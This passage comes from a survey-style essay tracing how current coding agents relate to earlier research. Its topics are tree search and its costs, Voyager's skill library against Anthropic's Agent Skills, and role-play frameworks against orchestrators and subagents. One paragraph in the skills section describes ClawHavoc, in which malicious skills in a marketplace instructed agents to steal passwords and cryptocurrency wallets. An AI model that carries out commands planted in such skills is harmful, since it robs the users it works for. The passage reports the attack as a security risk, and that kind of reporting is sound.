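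LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) uses real results instead of predicted ones. It turns ReAct into a tree by sampling several actions at each point and carrying out all of them. The model scores where each action led and writes a Reflexion-style note after a failed attempt. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Yan and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 correctly answered 63% of 100 HotpotQA questions with LATS, compared with 32% with ReAct and 38% with the best of 50 ReAct attempts. On WebShop, the simulated shopping site, LATS bought a fully correct product 38% of the time, compared with 28% for ReAct. As in the Reflexion experiments, the HotpotQA software showed the agent whether each answer was right, which a real product couldn't do.

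### Handing the problem to a planner

LLM+P leaves the search to a classical planner. The language model translates the task into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and then translates the planner's solution back into English. PDDL needs two files. The domain file lists every possible action, when it is allowed and what it changes. The problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. In this file, "b5 is on top of b3" is written as `(on b5 b3)`.

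In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 had to write only the problem file. A human expert supplied the domain file and one example translation. The paper tested 20 tasks in each of seven domains and counted correct plans, whether or not they were the shortest.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | Tree of Thoughts | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 5% | 90% |
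| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 0% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 0% | 90% |

Most of LLM+P's failures happened because GPT-4 left a fact out of the problem file, such as which floor tiles were next to each other. Without an example translation to follow, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain. Each method had 200 seconds per task, and Tree of Thoughts usually ran out of time because it made so many model calls.

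Coding agents probably don't use LLM+P because someone must first write a domain file that describes each action and its effects. An expert can do this for a robot bartender, but a developer who asks an agent to find out why users keep getting logged out can't say in advance what each possible edit would change. The agent has to discover most of the relevant facts as it works. Cost can't be the reason, since LLM+P needs very few model calls.

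Models may have become better at writing PDDL files. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models and found that some could write missing actions for a domain and help translate problems from ordinary language. This saves the expert some work, but a model can't supply facts that nobody knows yet.

### What a tree search costs

Suppose a search keeps $b$ states per round, asks for $k$ next steps from each, scores every step $v$ times and runs for $d$ rounds. The number of model calls is at most about

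$$d \times b \times (1 + k \times v),$$

where the 1 is the call that produces the proposals. In the Game of 24, $d$ is 3, $b$ is 5 and $v$ is 3. If the model proposes eight equations each time, the limit is 3 × 5 × (1 + 24) = 375 calls. The first round has only one starting state, which brings the number down to 275. Davidson and colleagues estimated about 70 visited states with four calls each, or 280 in total. A single chain-of-thought attempt takes one call.

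An ordinary agent already makes one call per step, so the depth cancels out and the search makes $b \times (1 + k \times v)$ times as many calls as a single run. Even modest settings, with three states, three proposals per state and one score per proposal, multiply the number of calls by 12. A coding task that normally takes 40 calls would take 480, and each call would also have to include the history of its branch.

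Tree of Thoughts made short model calls in the Game of 24, but Yao and colleagues report that it generated about 5,500 tokens per game, roughly 80 times as many as one chain-of-thought attempt. They put the cost at $0.74 per game, against $0.47 for 100 chain-of-thought attempts. But at the token prices implied by their other cost figures, the tokens they list for Tree of Thoughts would cost only $0.37, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.

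The most useful cost comparison is *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), which tested LATS and Reflexion against very simple alternatives on HumanEval's 164 short programming problems. One alternative asked GPT-4 for a solution up to five times, stopping when the code passed the example tests in the problem description. Another did the same but made the model's output more random on later attempts.

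| Method (GPT-4) | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Up to five attempts | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Up to five attempts, increasingly random | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, LATS cost about 55 times as much as the best simple method and solved fewer problems. Zhou and colleagues had reported that LATS solved 92.7%, but their GPT-4 baseline solved only 80.1%, and they did not test plain retries. Kapoor and colleagues used a newer GPT-4 that solved almost 90% on the first attempt, which left LATS little room to improve the result.

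LATS did raise the weaker GPT-3.5's score from 73.9% to 80.4%, but at roughly 200 times the cost. Starting with a cheap model and passing failed problems to more expensive ones solved 85.0% for $0.27, compared with $9.49 for LATS with GPT-3.5. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether methods like LATS would be worth their cost on harder tasks, such as fixing bugs in real projects.

Customers will pay for better results, so high cost alone doesn't keep a feature out of products. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.274 out of 1 at its "high" effort setting, for $0.47 per task, and 0.447 at its "max" setting, for about ten times as much. Tree search has to compete with these higher effort settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 50 to 200 rounds for LATS. If each round cost as much as a "high" run, a task would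 cost $23.50 to $94. The real figure could be lower, because branches share their early steps, or higher, because each round tries several actions.

### Judging unfinished work

Tree search saves effort only if the program can identify early which branches are worth continuing. In the crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes ruled out a correct word because it didn't recognise it, as when it treated the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues stopped the program from dropping branches, it did worse overall but came across the correct solution to three puzzles that the normal version never solved.

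Poor scoring isn't always the bottleneck. In the Game of 24, using the weaker GPT-3.5 as the judge lowered the success rate only from 74% to 64%, while using it to propose the equations lowered it to 31%. But it's much easier to judge whether three numbers can make 24 than whether a half-finished program is on the right track. If an agent renames a function that 30 files use, the tests may keep failing until it has updated the last file. A search that scored each step by the tests could abandon the right branch halfway through.

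One way to score a step is to finish the work from that point and check the result, which is slow. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the Retro-Search method continues from a step to a final answer and compares that with the correct one. This is possible in training, where the developer knows the correct answer, but not when a user asks a new question.

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search and gave it up, partly because the search depended on a second model to score partial answers, and that model was hard to train. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also decided against rewarding single reasoning steps because it was difficult to define a step or decide whether one was correct. One company's failed attempt doesn't show that the approach can't work, but DeepSeek was trying it on math, where final answers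 are easier to check than in most agent tasks.

### Actions that can't be undone

To try another branch, an agent has to return to an earlier state. This is easy for text, since the program can resend the earlier part of the conversation. But an agent that has sent an email or paid for a flight can't return to the state before it acted. Zhou and colleagues name the need to return to earlier states and cost as the two main limitations of LATS.

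Coding agents can undo their actions more easily. Moatless Tools, one of the two tree-search agents in Rombaut's study, keeps its file changes in memory rather than on disk, so it can branch from any point. The other, DARS-Agent, resets its container (an isolated copy of the working environment) and repeats every action that led to the branch point. A branch at step 30 requires rerunning 29 earlier actions, some of which may be slow tests. This takes extra time, but it works, so irreversible actions are a weak explanation for why coding agents lack tree search. They matter more for agents that shop, send messages or change live systems.

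### Exploring inside one chain of thought

Reasoning models can do some of this exploration without a search program, by going back and trying another approach within one chain of thought. DeepSeek found that words such as "mistake", "retry" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during R1-Zero's training. R1 also learned to reason for longer on harder problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from 2024 math competitions, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

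Backtracking within a single chain of thought is usually a better choice than tree search. The model can stop as soon as it finds a solution, needs no separate scoring calls, and can see why its earlier attempts failed. In Tree of Thoughts, a call working on one branch has no information about the others. However, backtracking in a chain of thought doesn't undo actions, so an agent that has already deleted a file still has to restore it.

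Cost and unreliable scoring are better explanations than trained reasoning for why products left tree search out at first. LATS appeared in October 2023, almost a year before o1, and coding agents released in the meantime mostly used ordinary loops too, so trained reasoning can't explain those early choices. Reasoning models later removed much of the incentive to lower the cost of search and make scoring more reliable.

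Tree search may still have influenced some products through training. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses it during reinforcement learning to find solutions for the model to learn from. A company that trained a model this way could ship it with a plain agent loop.

### Where search did ship

Moatless Tools implements full Monte Carlo tree search, with rewards from −100 to +100 passed back up the tree. Its developer made the search optional, so the same agent can also run in an ordinary loop. DARS-Agent has a model compare alternative actions and choose one, but it never revises earlier choices based on later results. Neither agent is widely used. When Rombaut counted, Moatless Tools had about 600 GitHub stars and DARS-Agent about 70, compared with 72,000 for Codex CLI. The steps in Moatless Tools closely match those of LATS, but the algorithm is much older than both, so on the code alone the link between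 them counts as "same mechanism only".

A simpler kind of search makes several complete attempts and picks one. Agentless generates 20 candidate patches by default and takes a majority vote. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the attempts are independent and a test reliably recognises a success, then the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and five attempts, that is about 83%. Real attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the gain is normally smaller. Still, this approach avoids two of the problems above, because nothing has to score unfinished work and each attempt can run in its own copy of the project. The attempts can also run at the same time, so the user doesn't wait five times as long.

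Some of the most expensive chatbot modes work in a similar way. Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, and OpenAI has described its "pro" models as using extra parallel computation. The companies have said little about how they choose or combine the results, so the resemblance to any particular paper's method is only loose.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for much longer. It keeps a collection of programs, has Gemini models propose changes, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. This suits problems such as finding a faster algorithm, where a program can measure every candidate exactly and a small improvement may justify thousands of attempts, but few everyday requests to a coding agent meet those conditions.

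### To-do lists and plan modes

The planning that did become common is much simpler. One form is a to-do list, like the task plan in Codex. The software stores and displays the list, but the model chooses the next step and can change the list at any time. Barbaste and colleagues list a to-do tool among the conventions that LangChain's Deep Agents shares with the coding agents they studied.

All four provider-native agents in that study also have a read-only plan mode. The agent can search the project and read files, but it isn't supposed to change anything. It writes a plan, the user approves it or asks for changes, and the agent then carries it out in its normal loop.

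Researchers had published plan-then-execute methods well before this. Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method from May 2023, told the model to devise a plan and then follow it, all in one answer. AutoCodeRover, a research agent, is closer to plan mode because it separates searching the code from writing the patch and gives the model different tools in each phase. Neither method pauses for a person's approval. Planning software before writing it is also much older than language models, so without a credit or some other link, these papers only loosely resemble plan mode.

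Plan mode also avoids most of the difficulties of tree search. The agent normally writes one plan instead of dozens of branches, and it writes the plan before changing anything it might need to undo. The user, who knows what the project is for, evaluates the plan.

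## Did Voyager's skill library lead to today's agent skills?

The available evidence suggests that today's agent skills and Voyager's skill library have separate origins, although the ideas are similar. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from May 2023, saved programs that had worked and reused them later, which avoided the repeated work that may result from planning every task from scratch. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when a task needs them. Most major coding agents now support them.

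### How Voyager fills its library

Minecraft has no set goal. Players explore, gather materials and craft better tools, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 play the game by writing JavaScript programs that control the character. Voyager repeats this cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's surroundings, inventory and past successes and failures. Its standing goal is to discover as many different things as possible, so in a desert it might suggest collecting cactus before looking for iron.
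2. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do the task. The software converts this, along with feedback from the game, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then finds the five stored programs whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program with those five in its prompt, so it can build on them.
4. The software runs the program and returns any errors and messages from the game. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist, the error message led it to craft a wooden axe instead.
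5. A separate GPT-4 call looks at the character's state and judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, this call suggests a fix and GPT-4 rewrites the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
6. If the task is complete, GPT-3.5 describes the program, and the software stores the program under the embedding of that description.

The check in step 5 relies on a model's judgment, but the model is given the inventory as evidence of what the program did. It still makes mistakes, such as sometimes failing to recognize spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider.

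### What the library added

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager discovered 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the versions of ReAct, Reflexion and Auto-GPT that Wang's team had adapted to Minecraft for comparison. Voyager also made wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as Auto-GPT. The team's test of Voyager without its skill library shows that very little of that speed came from the library. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds per goal, with three runs for each agent.

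| Goal | Auto-GPT | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone tool | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron tool | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond tool | never | never | 102 (one run of three) |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | never | 36 (two runs of three) | 19 |
| Golden sword, new world | never | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket, new world | never | 27 | 21 |
| Compass, new world | never | 26 | 18 |

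For the last four goals, the team emptied the character's inventory and put it in a new world, but let Voyager keep its library. The library reduced the number of rounds Voyager needed by 22% to 47%. It also helped Auto-GPT, which hadn't built it. Auto-GPT failed all 12 attempts at these goals on its own but succeeded in 4 with the library.

Other parts of Voyager mattered at least as much as the skill library. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items discovered by 93%, and removing the completion check reduced it by 73%. Wang and colleagues give no figure for removing the library and say only that progress leveled off in the later stages without it.

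### How an agent uses a skill

Anthropic announced Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which starts with a name and a short description. The launch post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, explains the design with a skill for working with PDF files. Claude could already understand PDFs but had trouble filling in forms.

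| Step | What happens | What enters the context window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A session starts, and the user asks Claude to fill in a form. | The request, and the name and description of every installed skill |
| 2 | Claude judges that the PDF skill is relevant and opens its SKILL.md with a shell command. | The skill's main instructions |
| 3 | SKILL.md refers to a file called forms.md, which Claude opens. | Instructions for filling in forms |
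| 4 | Claude runs a Python script from the folder that extracts the form's fields. | The script's output, but not the script or the PDF |
| 5 | Claude fills in the form. | The results of its commands |

The folder also contains reference.md, which Claude doesn't open because this task doesn't need it. Anthropic calls this design progressive disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), a name and description take about 50 tokens, a full SKILL.md about 500, and reference files 2,000 or more. An agent with 100 such skills would therefore start with about 5,000 tokens of skill text, compared with at least 250,000 if it loaded everything.

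### How similar are they?

| | Voyager | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Author | GPT-4 | A person, a model or both |
| Content | A program | Written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files |
| Retrieval | Software picks the five closest matches by embedding. | The model reads the descriptions and opens what looks relevant. |
| Verification | The program has to run, and a model has to judge the task complete. | The format requires no test. |
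| Growth | Automatic, after each success | People and agents write, copy and edit folders. |

Agent skills differ in content from Voyager's more than Anthropic's PDF example suggests. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) examined 601 skills in open-source projects and found that 85.5% had no additional files and only 47 had a folder of scripts. Most of these skills resemble written instructions more than they resemble Voyager's programs.

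Some researchers place both in one family. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, define a skill as

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R),$$

where $C$ determines when the skill applies, $\pi$ what to do, $T$ when to stop, and $R$ how to call it. In Voyager, $\pi$ is the program. In the PDF skill, it is the instructions and scripts, and the model has to judge for itself when it has finished. The definition is useful, but it is so broad that it also covers robot controllers. Jiang and colleagues themselves trace the idea to much older work, including "options" in reinforcement learning, which are reusable sequences of actions with conditions for starting and stopping. So their grouping is not evidence that Anthropic's designers learned from Voyager, especially since Voyager was one of the four papers from which they began following citations.

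### What the designers say about the origin

Anthropic's launch post doesn't mention Voyager. It compares writing a skill to "putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire". Barry Zhang, one of the post's three authors, said on launch day that skills came from a prototype built to show that Claude Code could do general work (recorded in Willison, 2025). The team then realized that "bash + filesystem were all we needed", meaning a command line and ordinary files.

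The earliest known skills fit this account. About a week before the launch, Willison asked Claude for a copy of its skills folder and received instructions and scripts for PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Anthropic already used them for Claude's document features. They look like a practical way to give a model detailed guidance on file formats. Anthropic's staff appear to have prepared them in advance, whereas Voyager learned its skills by playing.

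Another example from the designers, in Zhang and Murag's (2025) talk *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead*, is closer to Voyager. Claude kept writing the same Python script to style slides, so they asked it to save the script in a skill. The agent stored its own code for later use, although people noticed the repetition and decided what to save. Zhang also presented skills as a step toward continuous learning, which was Voyager's main aim.

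The link between Voyager and Agent Skills is therefore only a loose resemblance. Zhang gives a brief account and doesn't say what the team had read. Voyager was well known by 2025, so it may have had some influence, but a team whose agent could already read files had little need of the paper to think of written instructions.

Researchers developed Voyager's idea further before Anthropic released agent skills. Jiang and colleagues list JARVIS-1, another Minecraft agent; CRADLE, which plays various games; and AppAgent, which learns reusable steps for phone apps from demonstrations. *Odyssey* (2024) gave a Minecraft agent a broader skill library, which the agent used to obtain a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of attempts. Anthropic could have learned of the idea through these systems, but its posts about skills mention none of them.

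At least one small add-on for Claude Code explicitly credits Voyager, though the credit applies only to that add-on. The catalog ClaudSkills lists a community skill called Voyager Curation, whose description says the Voyager paper inspired it. The skill curates skills automatically but needs the user's approval.

### Agents that write their own skills

In the launch post, Anthropic said it hoped agents would eventually "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". By July 2026, two of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied had taken steps toward this. In Hermes, a background agent reviews completed tasks, writes new skills and corrects old ones, and another component maintains the collection. Gemini CLI uses a subagent to propose changes to skills for a person to review, and handles memory files in much the same way.

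Hermes comes closest to Voyager because it stores know-how from finished work without waiting for a person, but the link still counts as "same mechanism only". An important difference is that Voyager stores the exact program that completed the task. If Hermes writes instructions afterward, they may misidentify why the work succeeded, as Reflexion's note about the mug and the lamp did.

### How widely do people use skills?

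Support for skills spread quickly. OpenAI added them to Codex CLI and ChatGPT in December 2025, and by July 2026 nine of the eleven agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues supported them. The exceptions were Aider and mini-swe-agent. Eight of the nine load a skill's full instructions only when needed, as in Anthropic's design. The ninth, OpenClaw, loads them from the start but leaves out skills that can't run on the user's computer.

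Few established open-source projects included skills in February 2026, even though coding agents supported them. Galster and colleagues searched such projects for configuration files that month and found 2,853 repositories set up for coding agents (2,926 before they removed false matches). Only 158 of these (5.5%) contained a skill. A simpler context file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent loads in every session, appeared in 90.6%.

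That survey was done only four months after the launch and covered only projects that began before 2024. It also couldn't count skills that developers kept in their personal folders. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) searched public GitHub repositories much more broadly in July 2026 and found 3.8 million skill files in 282,200 repositories. About half were exact copies of another file, and the total includes templates and demonstrations, so people use far fewer distinct skills than it suggests. Still, the format had clearly spread far beyond a few enthusiasts by then.

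Skill collections also grow differently from Voyager's library. Voyager adds a program whenever it completes a new task, while developers often copy other people's skill folders. *Skill Constellations* (2026) traced 2.2 million cases of a repository adding a skill and found that almost all copies came from a few repositories. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) examined 84,200 skills and found that developers later mostly add to and refine the skills they have. They pay less attention to reliability, such as instructions for checking results or recovering from errors.

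Copying skills without checking them can be dangerous, because a skill can contain instructions for an agent to run commands on the user's computer. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Voyager's completion check wouldn't have stopped this, since a malicious skill can also do its advertised job.

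### Do skills improve results?

The most informative experiment is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It used 87 realistic tasks in eight fields, each with automatic tests and a set of skills that people had selected or written. The skills had to teach a general procedure without giving away the answer. *SkillsBench* tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, three times with the skills and three times without.

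On average, the human-curated skills raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. To compare agents with different starting points, Li and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved,

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{1 - p_{\text{without}}},$$

where the two $p$ values are the success rates with and without skills. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 46.8% to 66.5%, so $g$ was 0.197 / 0.532, or 37%.

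Skills helped most where models probably lacked specialized knowledge. They raised the success rate by 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. Short, focused skills worked much better than exhaustive documentation, which raised the rate by only 0.7 points. The skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed an unnecessarily complicated method.

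These averages probably overstate the benefit in everyday use. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each remaining task came with suitable skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) added irrelevant skills or had the agent search a collection of 34,000. Performance fell substantially as the agent had to do more of the selection itself, even when the right skills were available.

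Agent-written skills did much worse in SkillsBench. For this test, the agent wrote skills for the task and then tried to solve it using only those skills. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills.

| Agent and model | Human-curated skills | Agent-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
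| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Li and colleagues found that the agents sometimes diverted effort from the task to writing skills, never opened the skills they had written, or followed confident but wrong instructions. These findings are a reason for caution about asking an agent to write skills in advance, but they don't test Voyager's method, because Voyager saved a skill only after completing a task with it.

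Skills based on past work have had mixed results. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) generated skills from developers' earlier sessions with coding agents. With these skills, the share of runs that reported a successful check of the work rose from 43.1% to 58.9%, but the agents also took more turns and wrote more text. Skills from a randomly chosen developer had similar effects, so the agents may have benefited more from general reminders to test their work than from anything specific to a developer.

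Automatic improvement looks more promising. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts with a generic skill and repeatedly optimizes it. In its tests on SkillsBench, agents solved 60.7% of tasks with the optimized skills, 56.4% with human-curated ones, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with skills they had simply written themselves. The comparison with human-curated skills may not be quite fair, since the optimized skills contained knowledge specific to each task, while SkillsBench required its human authors to write for a whole class of problems.

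## Did role-play frameworks lead to orchestrators and subagents?

Role-play frameworks led to orchestrators and subagents only in part. Microsoft built a supported agent framework on AutoGen, one of the best-known multi-agent systems of 2023, but there is little evidence that the subagents in today's coding agents came from this research. The designs also differ a good deal. The 2023 systems mostly imitated conversations between people, often with job titles. In most current products, an orchestrator hands out parts of a task to subagents, which do the work and report back.

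### A trader, a programmer and a software company

*CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, tries to replace the person who keeps telling a chatbot what to do next. In its example, a person supplies an idea (a bot that trades stocks) and two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer. One model call makes the idea more specific. One copy of the model then plays the trader and gives one instruction at a time, while another plays the programmer and answers each with a solution and the words "Next request". They continue until the trader declares the task done or the chat reaches 40 messages.

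Much of CAMEL's prompt is meant to prevent recurring failures. The agent playing the programmer would start giving orders, repeat an instruction back, or promise to do something and then not do it. Sometimes the two agents thanked each other indefinitely.

In 453 votes on 100 tasks, people preferred CAMEL's answer 76.3% of the time and a single answer from GPT-3.5 10.4% of the time. CAMEL's agents also ran on GPT-3.5, but the stronger GPT-4 then turned their conversation into a final answer. The single answer was produced without GPT-4, so we can't tell from the votes how much the role play contributed.

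*ChatDev* credits CAMEL for its prompting method, which it applies to a simulated software company. It divides a project into design, coding and testing phases, which together contain five subtasks. Two agents, such as a reviewer and a programmer, discuss each subtask until the code stops changing or they reach ten rounds. Only the result goes on to the next phase, without the conversation that produced it. This handoff is the part of ChatDev that most resembles a modern subagent.

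*MetaGPT* replaced most of the conversation between agents with documents. A product manager writes requirements, an architect turns them into a list of files and interfaces, and a project manager assigns the work. An engineer then writes and runs the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests. The agents put their documents in a shared pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds it needs. *MetaGPT* aimed to avoid idle chatter, such as a product manager and an architect asking each other about lunch.

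Each team found that its own system was much better than the other's at producing code that runs.

| Who ran the test | What they measured | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT's team | Average human rating from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless), on seven tasks | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| ChatDev's team | Share of programs that compile and run, using GPT-3.5 | 88% | 41% |

Neither result is a good measure of the software's quality. A program can run without doing what the user asked, and 44% of ChatDev's programs still contained placeholders for missing code. MetaGPT scored 85.9% on HumanEval with GPT-4, while a newer version of GPT-4 scored 89.6% on its own in Kapoor and colleagues' tests.

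It is unclear whether the job titles themselves helped. In MetaGPT, the engineer alone produced code that scored 1.0 out of 4, compared with 4.0 for a team of four. But removing the product manager also removed the requirements document, so the gain may have come from writing down a plan first. ChatDev ran a better controlled test, which kept the workflow and deleted only the role descriptions. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. However, those descriptions also included instructions that a developer could put in an ordinary prompt, such as telling the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces and the reviewer to look carefully for bugs.

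### AutoGen's programmable conversations

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gave developers a toolkit for building their own conversations between agents. An AutoGen agent can combine a model, tools and input from a person, and the developer decides which agents talk to each other. In a simple setup, one agent writes code and a second runs it and sends back the output. In a group chat, a manager chooses the next speaker, and all the agents see the same conversation.

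*REF-022*, a set of notes on the paper, gives AutoGen's score on the MATH benchmark as 69.48%, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. One of AutoGen's agents only ran code, so the setup was close to a single agent with one tool, while plain GPT-4 had no tool. The higher score therefore doesn't show that conversation between agents helps with math.

### How an orchestrator works

Anthropic's Research feature, which the company described in June 2025, is a good example of a production system. A user might ask it for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

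1. A lead agent, the orchestrator, analyses the question and plans the search.
2. It starts several subagents, usually three to five according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, and gives each a different group of companies.
3. Each subagent runs its own agent loop in its own context window, with only the tools it needs for searching. The subagents work at the same time.
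4. Each one condenses what it found and sends that back. The lead agent never has to read all the pages.
5. The lead agent either starts more searches or writes the answer.
6. A separate agent adds the citations.

Step 4 is the main reason for the design. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic writes that "the essence of search is compression". If five subagents each read 40,000 tokens and return 1,000, the lead agent's context grows by 5,000 tokens instead of 200,000.

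Dividing the work can also save rereading. An agent that adds $c$ tokens at each of $T$ steps, and resends its whole history every time, processes about $cT^2/2$ tokens. If $n$ subagents share the steps equally, the total is about

$$n \times \frac{c\,(T/n)^2}{2} = \frac{cT^2}{2n},$$

so five subagents would process a fifth as much. In practice, subagents repeat some of each other's work, and the main attraction is that they can do far more searching in total. Anthropic's system therefore uses more tokens than a single agent.

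The figures usually quoted for the system have different baselines. According to ZenML, a software company that summarised Anthropic's post, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research tests. This is almost certainly a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 76%, because a gain of 90 percentage points would mean the single agent had failed nearly everything. The "15 times as many tokens" figure is relative to an ordinary chat. Anthropic put a single agent at about four times a chat, so the system used a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent.

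This makes the 90.2% hard to interpret. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A single agent given four times the tokens, or four attempts, might have closed much of the gap. But it might have run out of context window, which is the problem subagents solve.

### What today's coding agents kept

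Nine of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined support subagents, although Pi offers them only through an extension. In Hermes, a typical example, subagents start with a fresh conversation and return only a summary. They can't use a tool that the parent lacks, ask the user questions or, by default, start subagents of their own. Other products share more context. Codex CLI, for example, can give a subagent the whole conversation or just the last few turns, but it leaves out the intermediate tool calls and reasoning.

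| Idea | Systems of 2023 | Coding agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | One agent instructs another (CAMEL, ChatDev) | A parent agent writes a task for a subagent |
| Separate reviewers | ChatDev's reviewer and tester, MetaGPT's quality-assurance engineer | Claude Code's verification agent, the verifier in Hermes's team mode |
| Passing on results only | ChatDev | Common |
| Job titles | Chief executive, architect, programmer | Rare. Names such as "explore", "plan" and "worker" describe a function |
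| Conversation among equals | AutoGen's group chats | Rare. Messages mostly pass between parent and child |
| Parallel work | Mostly one agent at a time | Common, though Mistral Vibe runs one subagent at a time |

The last row weakens the case that subagents came from role play. One of the main advantages of subagents is that they can work in parallel, but ChatDev and MetaGPT both went through their stages in order.

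Hermes's team mode looks the most like MetaGPT. A planner divides the job, several workers do the parts, a verifier checks them and another agent combines the results. They coordinate by leaving structured notes in a shared database, much as MetaGPT's agents use their message pool. But programmers built AI systems around a shared "blackboard" decades before language models, so the grade is "same mechanism only".

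### Where the link is documented

Microsoft offers the clearest example of the 2023 research leading to a product. AutoGen's project page lists it as the top trending repository on GitHub in October 2023. A year later Microsoft used it to build Magentic-One, a research system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In October 2025 Microsoft announced its Agent Framework, explicitly presenting it as the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another of its toolkits. Two of AutoGen's creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, administer AG2, a volunteer-run version of the project.

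In October 2024, OpenAI released Swarm, an experimental teaching framework in which one agent can hand a conversation to another. For example, a general support agent might pass a customer to a refunds agent. OpenAI replaced Swarm in March 2025 with its Agents SDK, which it calls a production-ready version of Swarm. This history doesn't show where Swarm's designers got the idea. A handoff also differs slightly from delegation, because the second agent takes over the conversation instead of reporting back.

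Barbaste and colleagues found none of these frameworks in the coding agents. They inspected every dependency list and searched about four million lines of code for imports of LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI, Swarm and about a dozen others. They had expected to find at least some, and spent several weeks looking for counterexamples before accepting the result. Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's own frameworks. The nearest exceptions are in Aider and OpenCode. Aider has an optional help feature that can install the LlamaIndex library to search Aider's documentation, and OpenCode uses a toolkit from the company Vercel to communicate with different models.

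So AutoGen's code didn't reach these agents, though its ideas could have. Omnigent, a Databricks program that coordinates other companies' coding agents, does import a framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK.

The shared parent-and-worker design spread partly through copying between products. Barbaste and colleagues' source-code study found that the tool for starting subagents in OpenHands closely resembles Claude Code's, including an input called `subagent_type`, and found a note in Hermes that its orchestrator prompt is modelled on OpenClaw's. They interpret the shared design as "strong evidence of convergent evolution" because so many separate teams arrived at it. That is plausible, since dividing work among helpers is an obvious idea and much older than language models, but the teams were less separate than this interpretation requires.

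None of this copying traces back to the role-play papers. When the subagents in coding products are compared with ChatDev or MetaGPT, delegation and separate reviewers rate "same mechanism only", and everything else rates "loose resemblance".

### Why agent teams fail

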